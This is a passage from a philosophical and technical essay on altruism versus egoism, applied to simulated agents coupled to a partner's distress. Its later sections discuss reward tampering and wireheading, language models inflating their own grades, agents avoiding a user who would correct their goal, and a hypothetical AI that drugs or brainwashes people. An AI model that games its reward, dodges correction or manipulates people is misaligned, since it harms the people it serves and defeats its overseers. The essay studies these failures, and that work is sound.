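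Past rewards are harder to dismiss. A boy practices the piano because his mother rewards him with sweets, and twenty years later he plays alone at night for the music. The sweets explain how he came to love playing, but he no longer plays for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz would still see a taint of egoism in a wish for other people's welfare acquired this way, since the person has it only because having it was rewarded. They nevertheless call the wish altruistic, though not "classically" so.

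Their category includes both someone who has learned through rewards to want strangers comforted for the strangers' own sake and someone who still wants them comforted as a means to his own welfare. Batson's definition distinguishes the two by what they want now, regardless of where the desire came from.

### Concern that lasts only as long as the feeling

People can stop wanting to help for more than one reason. Cialdini's mood-freezing placebo removed the prospect of relief, which should stop only those who help in order to feel better.

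A calming drug removes the distress itself, as midazolam did for the rats. If a man's concern for the woman depends on that distress, the drug may stop him from helping her even though he wanted her to be all right.

Immanuel Kant held something close to the view that concern is second-rate if it depends on a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he wrote that conduct acquires true moral worth only when a person acts from duty and not from inclination. He imagined a kind man who has lost his sympathy for others because of his own sorrows, but still helps them because he ought to. Kant thought this was the first time the man's help had moral worth. But he did not call the man's earlier help selfish. He accepted that some people enjoy spreading happiness with no motive of vanity or self-interest, and denied only that this gives their actions moral worth.

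Kant's objection is about merit, and a more practical one is about dependability. Someone choosing a carer for an elderly father might prefer a dutiful person to a tender-hearted one who is no use on a bad day. Neither objection is about what the tender-hearted carer wants on a good day. A wish to eat also disappears when hunger does, but it is still a wish for food.

### Butler on hunger

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, built a reply to egoism on this comparison while Mandeville was still alive. His *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* separates self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites and affections, which are for particular things outside us, as hunger is for food. Out of self-love we want external things only as means to happiness, but an appetite rests "in the external things themselves."

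Butler argues for this by comparing food with a stone. A hungry man enjoys eating food but not swallowing a stone, because he has an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on an existing appetite for food. If people wanted nothing except pleasure, nothing they got could please them. Butler concludes that a person wholly taken up with self-love could not be happy, because happiness consists in getting the particular things one wants.

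Hunger is also the standard example of a homeostatic drive, so it is the best case for thinking that self-regulation can produce a desire for something outside oneself. A hungry animal looks for food, and it can do so without knowing that it has an energy level, let alone a set point. The egoist whom Kraut reconstructs from Plato says that all desires are like hunger. Butler could agree and count this in favor of his own view, since hunger aims at food.

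Butler then treats benevolence like any other affection. Every affection is one's own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying it. If that made it self-love, a man who ruins himself to take revenge on an enemy would be acting from self-love too, and we would need a new word to distinguish him from a man who coolly looks after his interests. For Butler, love of one's neighbor is no more and no less "interested" than ambition or a love of the arts. He even thinks it a safer source of satisfaction, because a benevolent man enjoys success as much as an ambitious man does, and if he fails he at least knows that he tried to do good.

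The largest gap in the argument concerns relief. Some pleasures may presuppose a desire for the thing that gives them, but relief from pain presupposes only the pain. Aspirin relieves people with headaches even if they never had an appetite for aspirin. Personal distress looks more like a headache than like a taste for something. Hunger can be relieved in this way too. People on a diet take drugs to blunt their appetite, and they are glad to be rid of the hunger without eating.

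Hunger is also an odd model for concern about others, because a hungry man wants the food for himself. Butler argued that we could not enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone unless we already had an appetite for food. This may defeat hedonism, but as Stich points out, a less strict egoism allows ultimate desires for one's own survival, wealth, power or prestige. Such an egoism could also allow an ultimate desire to eat.

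A desire can begin in a bodily imbalance and still be for something outside the body, so the fact that the man's wish began in his own discomfort does not prove that his own comfort is its aim. This shows only that he could want the woman to be all right, not that he does. Butler's evidence that people have such wishes is largely that people in every age have professed to find satisfaction in charity, and Batson and Shaw would not take their word for it.

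### Whose discomfort it is, and whom it is for

Butler's point that an affection can be mine without being about me holds for emotions as well as appetites. In *What is Sympathy*, Malbois (2023) distinguishes an emotion's object, which is what it is about, from its focus, which is whatever the person cares about that makes the object matter. Someone on a plane may fear being hurt in a crash because her children need her. The object of her fear is an injury to herself, but its focus is her children. Another parent may fear that his former partner will be hurt while flying in a wingsuit, because then nobody will take the children at the weekend. The object of his fear is an injury to his former partner, but its focus is his own plans.

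Malbois distinguishes the focus of an emotion from a mere cause. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood may be afraid of a friendly dog today without remembering the bite, so the bite is not part of the experience of fear. The focus is part of that experience, and it affects what the person does next. For example, a babysitter sees her small nephew pedaling his tricycle towards a table with a ceramic statue on it. She lunges for the boy or the statue, depending on which one she is afraid for.

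On this account, the man on the platform can be upset in two ways that might feel much the same to him. He may see her crying as bad for her, or as spoiling his quiet morning. Malbois counts any emotion focused on another person as sympathy, and argues that such emotions motivate help because caring about someone already involves wanting her to be well. An egoist would agree that the man's sadness is focused on her, but deny that it involves wanting her to be well. Feeling sad for her still hurts, and he might simply want the hurt to stop.

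Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, tried to explain altruism without appealing to the helper's own discomfort. According to *Nagel's Internalism*, he defines pure altruism as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's actions, simply because that interest gives the second person a reason to act. Ross (1983), in *The Status of Altruism*, traces the idea to Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which argues that awareness of how an act will benefit or harm someone can itself move a person to act.

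Nagel reasons by analogy with prudence. A traveler packs a coat for tomorrow's cold although she is warm now and feels no desire for one. Tomorrow's need gives her a reason today because she sees herself as a person who will be just as real tomorrow. In the same way, Nagel thinks, another person's need gives her a reason because that person is just as real as she is. If he is right, the man's distress may accompany his recognition of the woman's need without being what moves him to help.

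As its title suggests, Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* describes a way that another person's need could move somebody directly. Critics ask whether the account implicitly depends on a further mental event, such as a desire, to turn awareness into action. A vivid sense of someone else's trouble can also overwhelm people instead of drawing them in, and make them want to be alone, which is how Batson describes personal distress.

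### Sharing a feeling and catching one

De Waal doubts that this way of sorting motives fits the feelings in question. In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), he argues that the automatic matching of feelings he described to Batson evolved first, and that more complex forms of empathy, such as concern and perspective-taking, grew out of it as animals' cognition developed. A summary of his argument from the Santa Fe Institute says that altruism of this kind "derives its strength from the emotional stake it offers the self" in the other's welfare. If the other's pain is already partly the observer's, the observer's feelings don't seem to settle whose pain he wants to end.

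De Waal (2011) illustrates the idea with an example from Theodor Lipps, a psychologist who wrote about empathy in the early twentieth century. People watching an acrobat on a high rope tense up as though they were on it themselves. They can't feel anything outside their own bodies, but the acrobat's experience echoes inside them. Lipps denied that learning, association or reasoning could explain this.

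The observation about the rope is persuasive, but the conclusion about selfishness does not follow from it. A shareholder can end his stake in a company's welfare by selling his shares. A founder may have a stake she would never sell, because she wants the company to thrive after she is gone. People's emotional stakes in another's welfare may differ in the same way, even though the word "stake" covers both kinds.

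Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century, separated catching a feeling from sympathizing, a distinction that de Waal blurs. People who arrive gloomy at a cheerful pub become cheerful themselves, but that does not make them glad for anybody. As Malbois summarizes him, sympathy is being sorry for someone in pain, or glad about someone's happiness, which a person can do without feeling the other's emotion or taking the other's perspective.

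If that is right, a man who has caught the woman's misery and wants to shake it off is not sympathizing with her, however much his misery resembles hers. Batson thinks perspective-taking plays a large part in arousing concern, but Scheler thinks sympathy is possible without it.

De Waal and Scheler may be describing different moments. Resonance may come first and make another person's trouble hard to ignore, and feeling sorry for that person may come a second later, or not at all. If so, De Waal's account explains how the concern arose but does not settle whether it aims to help the other person or to relieve one's own distress.

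### A pill for the onlooker

The shareholder example suggests testing the man on the platform by making him an offer for his stake. The offer is a pill that will permanently remove all his distress, with no guilt and no memory of the scene, while the woman goes on crying. In the arithmetic used earlier, relief is worth 10 units to him, the effort of comforting her takes away 4, and swallowing a pill takes away perhaps 1. If he wants relief, the pill leaves him 9 ahead and comforting her leaves him 6 ahead. Boarding a train would leave him with some distress, but the pill leaves none, so being very upset cannot by itself give a selfish man a reason to stay.

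The opposite offer is just as informative. The man can press a button that will bring the woman's sister to her within minutes, but he will never find out that she came, and he will go on feeling as wretched as he does now. This is Kraut's example of a parent who provides for their children after their own death, set in a railway station.

| What the man ultimately wants | Pill that ends his distress and leaves her in trouble | Button that ends her trouble and leaves him distressed |
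|---|---|---|
| Relief from his distress | Takes it and goes back to his newspaper | Has no reason to press it |
| Her to be all right | Takes it only if he will still help her | Presses it |
| Relief, but only through her recovery | Gets nothing he wants | Gets nothing he wants |
| To do his duty | Still has to help her | Presses it, if duty requires her rescue |

The third row is the desire that Sober and Wilson attribute to empathic people, which no raffle prize could satisfy. A man with that desire responds to the offer of the pill as an altruist would, and only the button distinguishes him from one. The last row shows that refusing an easy exit does not by itself prove concern, as Oster's dutiful students demonstrated.

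Taking the pill need not be selfish either. A paramedic might take it gladly to steady his hands and do a better job, and what matters is whether he still helps afterwards. But a man who knows that his concern depends on his distress can foresee that the pill will leave him indifferent to the woman in need. If he wants her to be all right, he will refuse it until she is safe, much as someone with a report to finish refuses a second glass of wine. Once she is safe, he can take it with a clear conscience, whereas someone who only wants relief has no reason to wait.

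It matters a great deal whether a person accepts the calming pill or somebody else puts it in his tea. Giving it to him secretly shows what his concern depends on, while offering it to him shows what he wants. The studies with midazolam, acetaminophen and placebo painkillers all administered the treatment, and none let the helper choose between becoming calm and rescuing the other.

In experiments by Stocks and colleagues, participants who felt empathy still helped when they expected to forget about the other person's need. This is the closest the experiments come to offering participants a pill for their own distress, though expecting to forget later is a weaker form of relief than a pill that works at once.

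### Would evolution trust a parent's feelings?

Sober and Wilson think we can work out what motives natural selection would have given parents. They chose parental care because it normally raises the parent's own fitness, which explains how it could have evolved. Human parents want their children to do well, and natural selection could have produced this desire in three ways. Parents could have evolved to want the child's welfare for its own sake. They could have evolved to care ultimately only about their own pleasure and pain, and to feel bad when their children do badly. Or they could have evolved to have both kinds of motive.

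They compare the designs on availability, energy use and reliability. They see no reason to think that a direct desire would have been less available in an ancestral population, or would have used more energy, than a desire that runs through feelings. But they argue that a design that includes a direct desire would fail least often, and selection should favor it because a parent who fails to act may have no grandchildren.

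Stich distinguishes two versions of the indirect design to test the argument piece by piece. In what he calls current pain hedonism, the child's need makes the parent feel bad now, and she believes helping will stop the bad feeling. In future pain hedonism, she may feel nothing yet, but she believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. Either way, she ends up wanting to do whatever will help her child most, as an altruistic parent would.

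Sober and Wilson object that the link from belief to feeling will sometimes fail, and that the feeling also has to be strong enough. A parent's pleasure in a thriving child has to exceed her pleasure in chocolate ice cream or a massage, and that takes delicate tuning. Stich replies that fear has the same problem, since the sight of a tiger on the path has to frighten you far more than the thought of stubbing your toe as you run. Selection could have given us an ultimate desire to take cover whenever we believe we are in danger, but it used fear instead. The philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out that altruistic parents need tuning too, since their desire to help the child has to outweigh all their other desires.

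Sober and Wilson also argue that two routes to helping are better than one. If each route moved a parent to act nine times in ten, and they failed independently, at least one would work 99 times in 100. Stich accepts the arithmetic but notes that backups have drawbacks and that organisms often evolve without them, as humans did with the heart and liver. Sober and Wilson give no reason to think that the benefits of a second route to parental care would have outweighed its drawbacks.

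He takes their remaining argument much more seriously. A hedonistic parent helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better. If it doesn't, she may blame her method and try another, but she may also conclude that looking after children is no way to feel good, and do less of it. The child's survival therefore depends on a belief that evidence can change, even misleading evidence, whereas a direct desire for the child's welfare doesn't require that belief.

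Stich answers that the link between helping and relief need not be an ordinary belief. Psychologists and philosophers describe states that work like beliefs in some kinds of reasoning but hardly change in response to evidence, which he calls sub-doxastic. The rules of grammar in a speaker's head are the usual example, if Noam Chomsky is right about them. A speaker may hold a completely mistaken theory of her own grammar and still talk as before. Young children also seem to have innate assumptions about physical objects that persist and influence them even after they learn better physics. If the link were like that, a hedonistic parent would want to help her child as reliably as an altruistic one, and natural selection would not favor the altruist. The hedonistic parent's wish to help would still be instrumental, since she would have it only as a way to feel better.

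On this answer, a parent in pain can't unlearn the belief that feeding the baby will stop the pain, but may still discover that walking out of earshot also stops it, with less trouble. Walking away would then serve the same purpose as the pill. There would have been selection pressure against such escapes, and a direct desire for the child's welfare prevents them because leaving does not satisfy it.

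Stich's future-pain parent is much better protected. If a fixed state makes her expect to feel bad whenever she fails to help, whatever else she does, she will refuse the pill because she won't believe it works. So the reliability argument has some force against one kind of hedonistic parent but little against the other, and it does not show that actual parents are altruists. Stich does not conclude that they are egoists either, only that the argument leaves the possibility open. Later, in the abstract of a talk, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2013) wrote that it may be premature to look for evolutionary explanations of something whose existence is still unclear.

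Even a sound argument about parents would not apply to the man on the platform, because he is not the woman's father. Applying it to him would also require Batson's proposal that concern for strangers is parental care extended beyond one's own children.

### Who can have an ultimate goal at all

Parental care is far older than humans, and much of it may involve no goals in Batson's sense. A creature that tries another route and stops when it arrives has a goal only if it wants some change in the world as it experiences it. Batson and Shaw think many species can't want such a change, because doing so generally takes a developed neocortex like that of higher mammals, especially humans. To have another's welfare as an ultimate goal, a creature must also perceive a change it wants in the other's world, as distinct from its own, and seek that change as an end in itself.

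The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sea slugs learn from rewards, so learning from rewards does not by itself make a creature an egoist that aims at its own welfare. A newborn that cries by reflex when it hears another baby cry has no goal, selfish or unselfish.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of de Waal's findings, the higher forms of empathy require a sharp distinction between self and other. Children under two lack this distinction, and the only other animals that draw it are apes, dolphins and elephants, which all have large brains. His doubts about the selfish-unselfish contrast are therefore most convincing for animals and infants that lack the distinction, since a creature that cannot tell its own distress from another's cannot be trying to relieve one rather than the other. An adult on a railway platform can tell the two apart, and so can choose between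 the pill and the button.

Rats are a borderline case. They are mammals with a neocortex, but they are not on de Waal's list, and "higher mammals" is not a precise term. Researchers could partly test whether a rat has a goal by jamming the door it has learned to open and putting a lever that opens the same tube on the far side of the arena. A rat that searched until it found the lever would meet one of Batson and Shaw's conditions for having a goal, but this would not show whether the goal was to free the other rat or to relieve its own distress.

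## Would a machine coupled to another's distress take an easy way out?

Nobody can explain the pill to a rat, but an engineer can add it to a simulated world as one more action and see whether the agent chooses it. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal gave their agents such an action. Some of the agents could walk away from the partner, but the program added the partner's distress to their own at any distance, so walking away brought no relief.

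### Cutting the signal from outside

Sanyal cut the signal himself. His agent does not learn by trial and error. It has a planner that predicts the agent's own internal state under each possible sequence of actions and picks the sequence with the best score. A good predicted mood raises the score, while arousal and distress lower it. The partner affects the score only through the agent's distress, which includes a share of the partner's:

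d = d_self + λ·d_partner

Each d on the right is how far an energy level falls below the set point. The coupling strength λ (lambda) plays the same role as Yoshida and Man's w.

In the simplest task, a possessor with an energy of 0.55 holds one piece of food, and its passive partner has an energy of 0.20. The possessor can eat the food, pass it or do nothing. The task is small enough for Sanyal to calculate that the possessor switches from eating to passing at a coupling strength, λ, of about 0.91. The threshold is high because the possessor is short of energy too, so it gives up its food only if the partner's shortfall counts almost as much as its own. At a λ of 0.95, it passes the food and ends with 0.54, while the partner ends with 0.44. Without coupling, it eats the food and ends with 0.79, while the partner ends with 0.19.

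In a longer task, the food is at one end of a corridor, the partner is at the other and a hazard lies in between. The coupled agent fetches the food, carries it past the hazard and hands it over on the ninth of 18 steps. It finishes with less energy than an uncoupled agent (0.605 against 0.745), but its partner finishes with more (0.27 against 0.02).

Sanyal then tested the coupling by switching it off, replacing the partner's energy level with a wrong one, or carrying out a sham operation that changed nothing. Helping continued after the sham operation and disappeared after either of the others. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so the helping depended on an accurate signal from the partner. He ran every condition 64 times, but the tasks involve no chance and the runs were identical, so each condition amounts to a single result.

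Coupling did not guarantee a rescue. When Sanyal made living and moving use little energy, the agent helped in the corridor at every tested λ from 0.25 to 1. When he made them use more, it did not help at any tested λ. The agent may have found no plan that delivered the food in time, or only plans that used too much energy, and the results do not distinguish these explanations.

Switching off the coupling for the agent, like putting the calming pill in the man's tea, doesn't show whether the agent would have switched it off itself. The planner's design suggests that it would, because the planner scores plans only by the internal state it predicts, and the best predicted state comes from switching off the coupling and then eating the food.

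### Looking away, in numbers

Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of adding an exit. Suppose the Possessor's energy is High, the Partner's is Low, and the Possessor has a third action, looking away. As before, the drive is 0.051 at High and 2.996 at Low, the Partner's drive counts half as much as the Possessor's own, and an unfed agent at High has a 10% chance of falling to Low. A Partner that has just received food stays High for that step.

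If the Possessor does not eat, its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996, or 0.346. The table gives the expected drive after each action. One row seems to be off by 0.001 because the figures are rounded.

| Action | Own drive | Partner's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.051 | 1.498 | 1.549 |
| Pass the food | 0.346 | 0.026 | 0.371 |
| Look away, and the unseen partner no longer counts | 0.346 | 0 | 0.346 |
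| Look away, and the unseen partner still counts | 0.346 | 1.498 | 1.844 |

If looking away removes the partner's share, the agent does best to look away. This beats passing the food by only 0.026, half the small drive that even a well-fed partner has. Stronger coupling increases the advantage of looking away, which doubles at a weight of 1. If the partner still counts when unseen, looking away is the worst choice in the table.

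How long the relief lasts also matters. If the agent has to look away again at every step, as if covering its eyes with its hands, it can't eat and soon goes hungry. Its expected drives over two steps then add up to about 0.96, against 0.60 if it passes the food and then eats. If a single act shuts the partner out for good, the agent has a much stronger incentive to escape, because it can then eat at every step and keep its drive at 0.051. If it cares for the partner instead, the best it can do is an average drive of about 0.24, because one of the two goes unfed at every step.

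An agent could also turn down the weight instead of looking away. If it looks one step ahead from this state, it passes the food whenever the weight is above its own chance of going hungry, 0.1. So if it could turn the weight down only from 0.5 to 0.2, it would do so and still feed its partner, like the paramedic who takes the pill to steady his hands. If it could turn the weight down to zero, it would do that and eat the food itself.

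### Comfort for oneself and rescue by someone else

The coupled agent does much better on the other two tests that researchers gave people. In the comfort test, somebody feeds the Possessor for free, so its energy stays High whatever it does. Eating then gains it nothing, while passing the food lowers its total drive from 1.549 to 0.077. Comfort makes it more willing to help, the opposite of what Cialdini's mood theory predicts for people.

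This result depends on how the designer combines the two drives. Yoshida and Man square each energy level and add the results. If a designer instead added the energy levels and squared the sum, a well-fed agent at 0 whose partner is at −0.6 could eat three extra pieces of food, reach 0.3 and bring the sum, 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.6), to zero. Overeating would eliminate its drive while its partner stayed hungry. In Yoshida and Man's version, the same three pieces of food would raise the drive from 0.18 to 0.27.

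In the rescue test, a stranger feeds the Partner. The Partner's share drops to 0.026, just as it would if the Possessor had passed the food. The Possessor gets no extra reward for being the rescuer, so it goes back to eating.

On both tests, the coupled agent behaves as Batson expects an altruist to behave. But the bystander in the Piliavins' account, who helps to relieve his own distress, would pass both too. Distinguishing him from the altruist requires a test in which the subject can easily leave without helping.

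### Why closing one's eyes should not work

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, has approached this question by studying the human brain. His *Social drives 1* (2025) treats the brain as a learning system with a built-in reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. One part of that reward, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant.

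In Byrnes's account, Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be well and leads them to help. It also teaches them to ignore suffering, because not noticing it ends the unpleasantness too. They can think about something else, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, or decide that he is an enemy, doesn't matter or is really doing fine. Batson and Shaw described similar ways of getting rid of concern.

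Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why a reward has to respond to what a person believes as well as to what she sees. Evolution could equip the brain to detect a large spider in view, but not one that is somewhere nearby. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person might at first also avoid places where she expects one, because the two situations are alike. With experience, she would learn that closing her eyes stops the unpleasantness. He thinks the brain prevents this by letting learned predictions feed into the reward signal, so that believing a spider is near is unpleasant too. In the same way, people can be unhappy about a friend who is suffering far away.

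In the food-sharing world, this determines whether a partner still counts in the agent's drive when the agent can't see it. However, an agent whose distress follows its beliefs still has a reason to escape distress by avoiding distressing beliefs, and Byrnes says that people do this through motivated reasoning.

He therefore finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests several reasons. People enjoy imagining themselves as someone others would admire for compassion, a pleasure he calls Approval Reward. Anxiety can hold their attention against their will. Love may also hold it, as may an innate drive to think about and spend time with other people.

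Batson defines the wish for approval as egoistic, and empathic people were no less helpful in experiments where nobody would learn if they refused. Byrnes can answer that people who are sure nobody will find out may still feel a little of what they would feel if somebody might. That makes his account hard to refute. When a reader suggested experiments on related parts of the theory, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. His account is best taken as a hypothesis about the brain and a source of ideas for designing machines.

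In his view, approval also explains why people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they noticed it. Sympathy Reward relieves their distress, which should only bring them back to where they started. The coupling equation has the same limit, because no drive can fall below zero.

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers building both rewards into a future brain-like AI. He would also make paying attention to people somewhat rewarding for the AI, which would give it a reason to stay with someone in distress. But that reason would be egoistic, and it would apply equally to someone who needed nothing.

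### Making the partner happy by force

A machine that can't look away could still end its distress by changing the person it is coupled to. Byrnes points out that Sympathy Reward gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put him in a machine that simulates a pleasant life, regardless of what he has said he wants. People rarely do such things because their wish for approval is usually stronger.

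In his 2026 notes, he worries that a powerful AI with sympathy alone would turn to "ruthless bliss-maxxing", for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He hopes that something like Approval Reward would balance this by making the AI proud of being honest and of respecting people's preferences. But he notes that an AI that wants admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. He thinks sympathy should be able to influence the AI without overriding everything else, but he does not know how strong it would need to be.

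The danger depends on which of the partner's variables the coupled machine shares. A machine coupled to a person's feeling of hunger could give her an appetite suppressant, while one coupled to her energy level would have to feed her, even if she was fasting by choice. Neither design takes account of what she wants.

### Judging the future by the present goal

Engineers call it wireheading when an agent manipulates its reward signal instead of doing its task. The word comes from experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and neglected food. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. A coupled agent would tamper with the function by turning down the weight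 on its partner's distress, and with the input by covering its eyes or making a starving partner look well fed.

In one example of input tampering, an agent in a small grid receives rewards for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. It can attach fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs, since an agent that remembers attaching a fake diamond knows that it isn't real. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly, the agent sometimes gets accurate evidence about the task, and the agent has no reason to alter the model that produces its beliefs.

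In the food-sharing world, the right belief about a Partner the agent has left is easy to work out. If nobody else feeds it, a Partner last seen at Low is still at Low, and one last seen at High is more likely than not to be at Low after seven unfed steps. If the agent's drive followed this belief, the drive would rise steadily while the agent was away, giving the agent a reason to go back.

Belief alone does not protect the weight. To protect it, Everitt and colleagues use an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work, in which the agent scores every future it imagines with its current reward function. Suppose the Possessor can take a pill that sets the weight to zero. If it scores the next step with the weight it will have then, the pill gives 0.346 and passing the food gives 0.371. Lower is better, so it takes the pill. If it uses its present weight, the pill gives 1.844, so it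 passes the food.

An agent of this kind can treat its own future behaviour in two ways, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with a second grid. The agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and a user will correct it to favour diamonds if the agent walks past. If the agent foresees that a new reward function will change what it does later, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its present goal will keep controlling its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

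Both designs have a drawback in a helper. An agent that foresees the change will refuse the pill until its partner is safe, as would a person who wanted the woman on the platform to be all right. But it will also avoid a designer who wants to lower the weight for a good reason, for example because the agent is feeding the wrong partner. An agent that does not foresee the change will accept the correction. But it will also take the pill for a small reward, expecting to keep feeding its partner, and then stop feeding it.

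The table applies these designs to three offers. In the last column, the agent can get the partner fed, but afterwards it will have no record of this and will still register the partner as hungry.

| What the agent tries to keep low | Look away, or fake a well-fed partner | Set the weight to zero | Rescue the partner and lose the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive it will register from what it observes | Accepts | Accepts | Has no reason to |
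| The drive it will register from what it believes | Refuses | Accepts | Has no reason to |
| The drive as its present weight and beliefs measure it, without foreseeing changes in its own behaviour | Refuses | Accepts for a small payment | Accepts |
| The same, foreseeing those changes | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

Only the design in the last row behaves on all three offers like someone who wants the partner to be well. It still adds the partner's drive to its own, so adding them does not by itself make an agent selfish. Selfishness depends on whether the agent acts to improve the partner's condition or its own future reading of that condition.

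Everitt and colleagues prove their claims under assumptions that a real machine may not meet, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also don't address goals that arise from an agent's internal rewards, which they leave to later work, so applying their designs to a homeostatic drive goes beyond what they established.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) comes closer to the case of a helper. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. The paper builds a small mathematical model of such care. It includes one trial with a false report about the recipient and another with the recipient hidden from view, and it measures care by the recipient's actual state. The paper leaves open whether a large model would form the necessary picture of who needs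 what.

### What learning systems do with a shortcut

Everitt and colleagues ask what a perfect planner would have reason to do, but experiments with learning systems give messier results. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models on simple tasks, such as summarising a news story in one sentence, and had them grade their own answers. When these grades served as the reward, the reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while their quality, measured separately, stayed at about 0.05. When the separate measure served as the reward, quality reached about 0.20.

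Their mathematical argument is that if faking always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most 0.8, faking is better by at least 0.2 at any moment. An agent whose reward depends on its own reports of its partner's condition has the same incentive to fake them.

In another condition, the models graded themselves but the grade had no effect on the reward. Even without an incentive to inflate the grade, they overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. A machine could therefore rate its partner as fine simply because it judges badly.

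Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave larger models text versions of small grid tests like those with rocks and diamonds. Without special training, the models earned high visible rewards but fell short on a hidden safety measure. Further training on the reward widened the gap, because the models settled on strategies that earned reward early, before they had discovered safer ones. Some apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task, so a helper that doesn't use an exit may not have understood what the exit does.

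Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested homeostatic agents with a button that satisfied all their needs at once. The agents had no partner. Their task was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Their needs were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew over time, and relieving them was rewarding. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In another task, adding the button reduced the count from 20 of 20 to none.

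This was not the agents' best strategy. The reward for relief was the fall in drive, so an agent couldn't collect more of it than the drive it started with, which was 0.75. Reaching the goal earned a further reward, and in every layout Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more in total than any amount of button-pressing. The best possible agent would press once or twice and then finish the task.

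Depending on the settings, the agents pressed the button on between 6% and 27% of steps. Choosing at random would give 14%, and their choices in general stayed close to random, so they don't look like addicts either. Metoyer suggests, though he did not test this, that even a random agent presses often enough to keep its needs low, so the frequent small reliefs drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

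A small price on the button restored the task. The table gives the results for one setting, with 20 runs at each price.

| Price per press | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

The results come from two simple tasks and one learning method, PPO, but Yoshida and Man trained their agents with the same method. A coupled agent would also have more incentive to take an easy way out than Metoyer's agents did, because his had a separate reward for finishing the task, which made finishing the best strategy. Yoshida and Man's Possessor has only its drive, so if a single act could permanently remove the partner from that drive, that act would be its best strategy.

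### An experiment with an exit

An experimenter could run Batson's test on a coupled agent by adding an exit to the food-sharing world, a single act that permanently cuts the signal from the Partner. In one version, the agent's drive would count only what the agent observes. In the other, the drive would keep counting the Partner's estimated energy after the signal was cut. In both, the Partner would stay hungry out of sight until somebody fed it, and the run would continue whatever happened to the Partner, as in Sanyal's tasks.

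Low and high penalties for exiting would correspond to Batson's easy and difficult escapes. With a β of 1 and Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, the permanent exit is worth about 0.18 more than caring for a hungry partner. An agent that counts only what it observes should therefore leave if the penalty is below 0.18 and stay if it is above. The table gives the predictions for no penalty and for one well above 0.18.

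| Agent | No exit | Free exit | Exit costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help |
| Coupled to what it observes | Helps | Leaves | Helps |
| Coupled to what it believes | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Batson's side found the pattern in the second row among people who felt little empathy, and the pattern in the third row among people who felt a lot.

Metoyer's results suggest some precautions. The agents should learn to help before the exit appears, because agents that have an exit from the start may never discover that feeding the Partner brings relief. Their failure to help would then be weak evidence about their goal. After the exit appears, they need enough training to learn what it does. Some runs should include a dummy action that has no effect but carries the same penalty as the exit, so that the experimenter can tell whether agents take the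 exit for its effect or at random. The experimenter should also measure the Partner's actual energy, not the agent's estimate of it.

A further condition would let the agent set the weight to zero while leaving the signal intact. Agents trained by PPO learn from the rewards they actually receive, so they would probably learn to do this. Sanyal's planner is better suited to the test, because a programmer could make it score each imagined future with either the weight it would have then or the weight it has now. His one-step world is small enough that the programmer could calculate the right answer in advance and check the planner against it.

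Batson had to infer people's unknown goals from their behavior. An engineer writes the machine's drive, so a perfect planner's choice follows from it, and only learning agents can surprise us. They do so quite often. Metoyer wrote down his predictions before each of his later rounds of training, and the results did not support 9 of his 23 hypotheses. He expected about 3 of the 20 runs to learn the task when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, but all 20 did.
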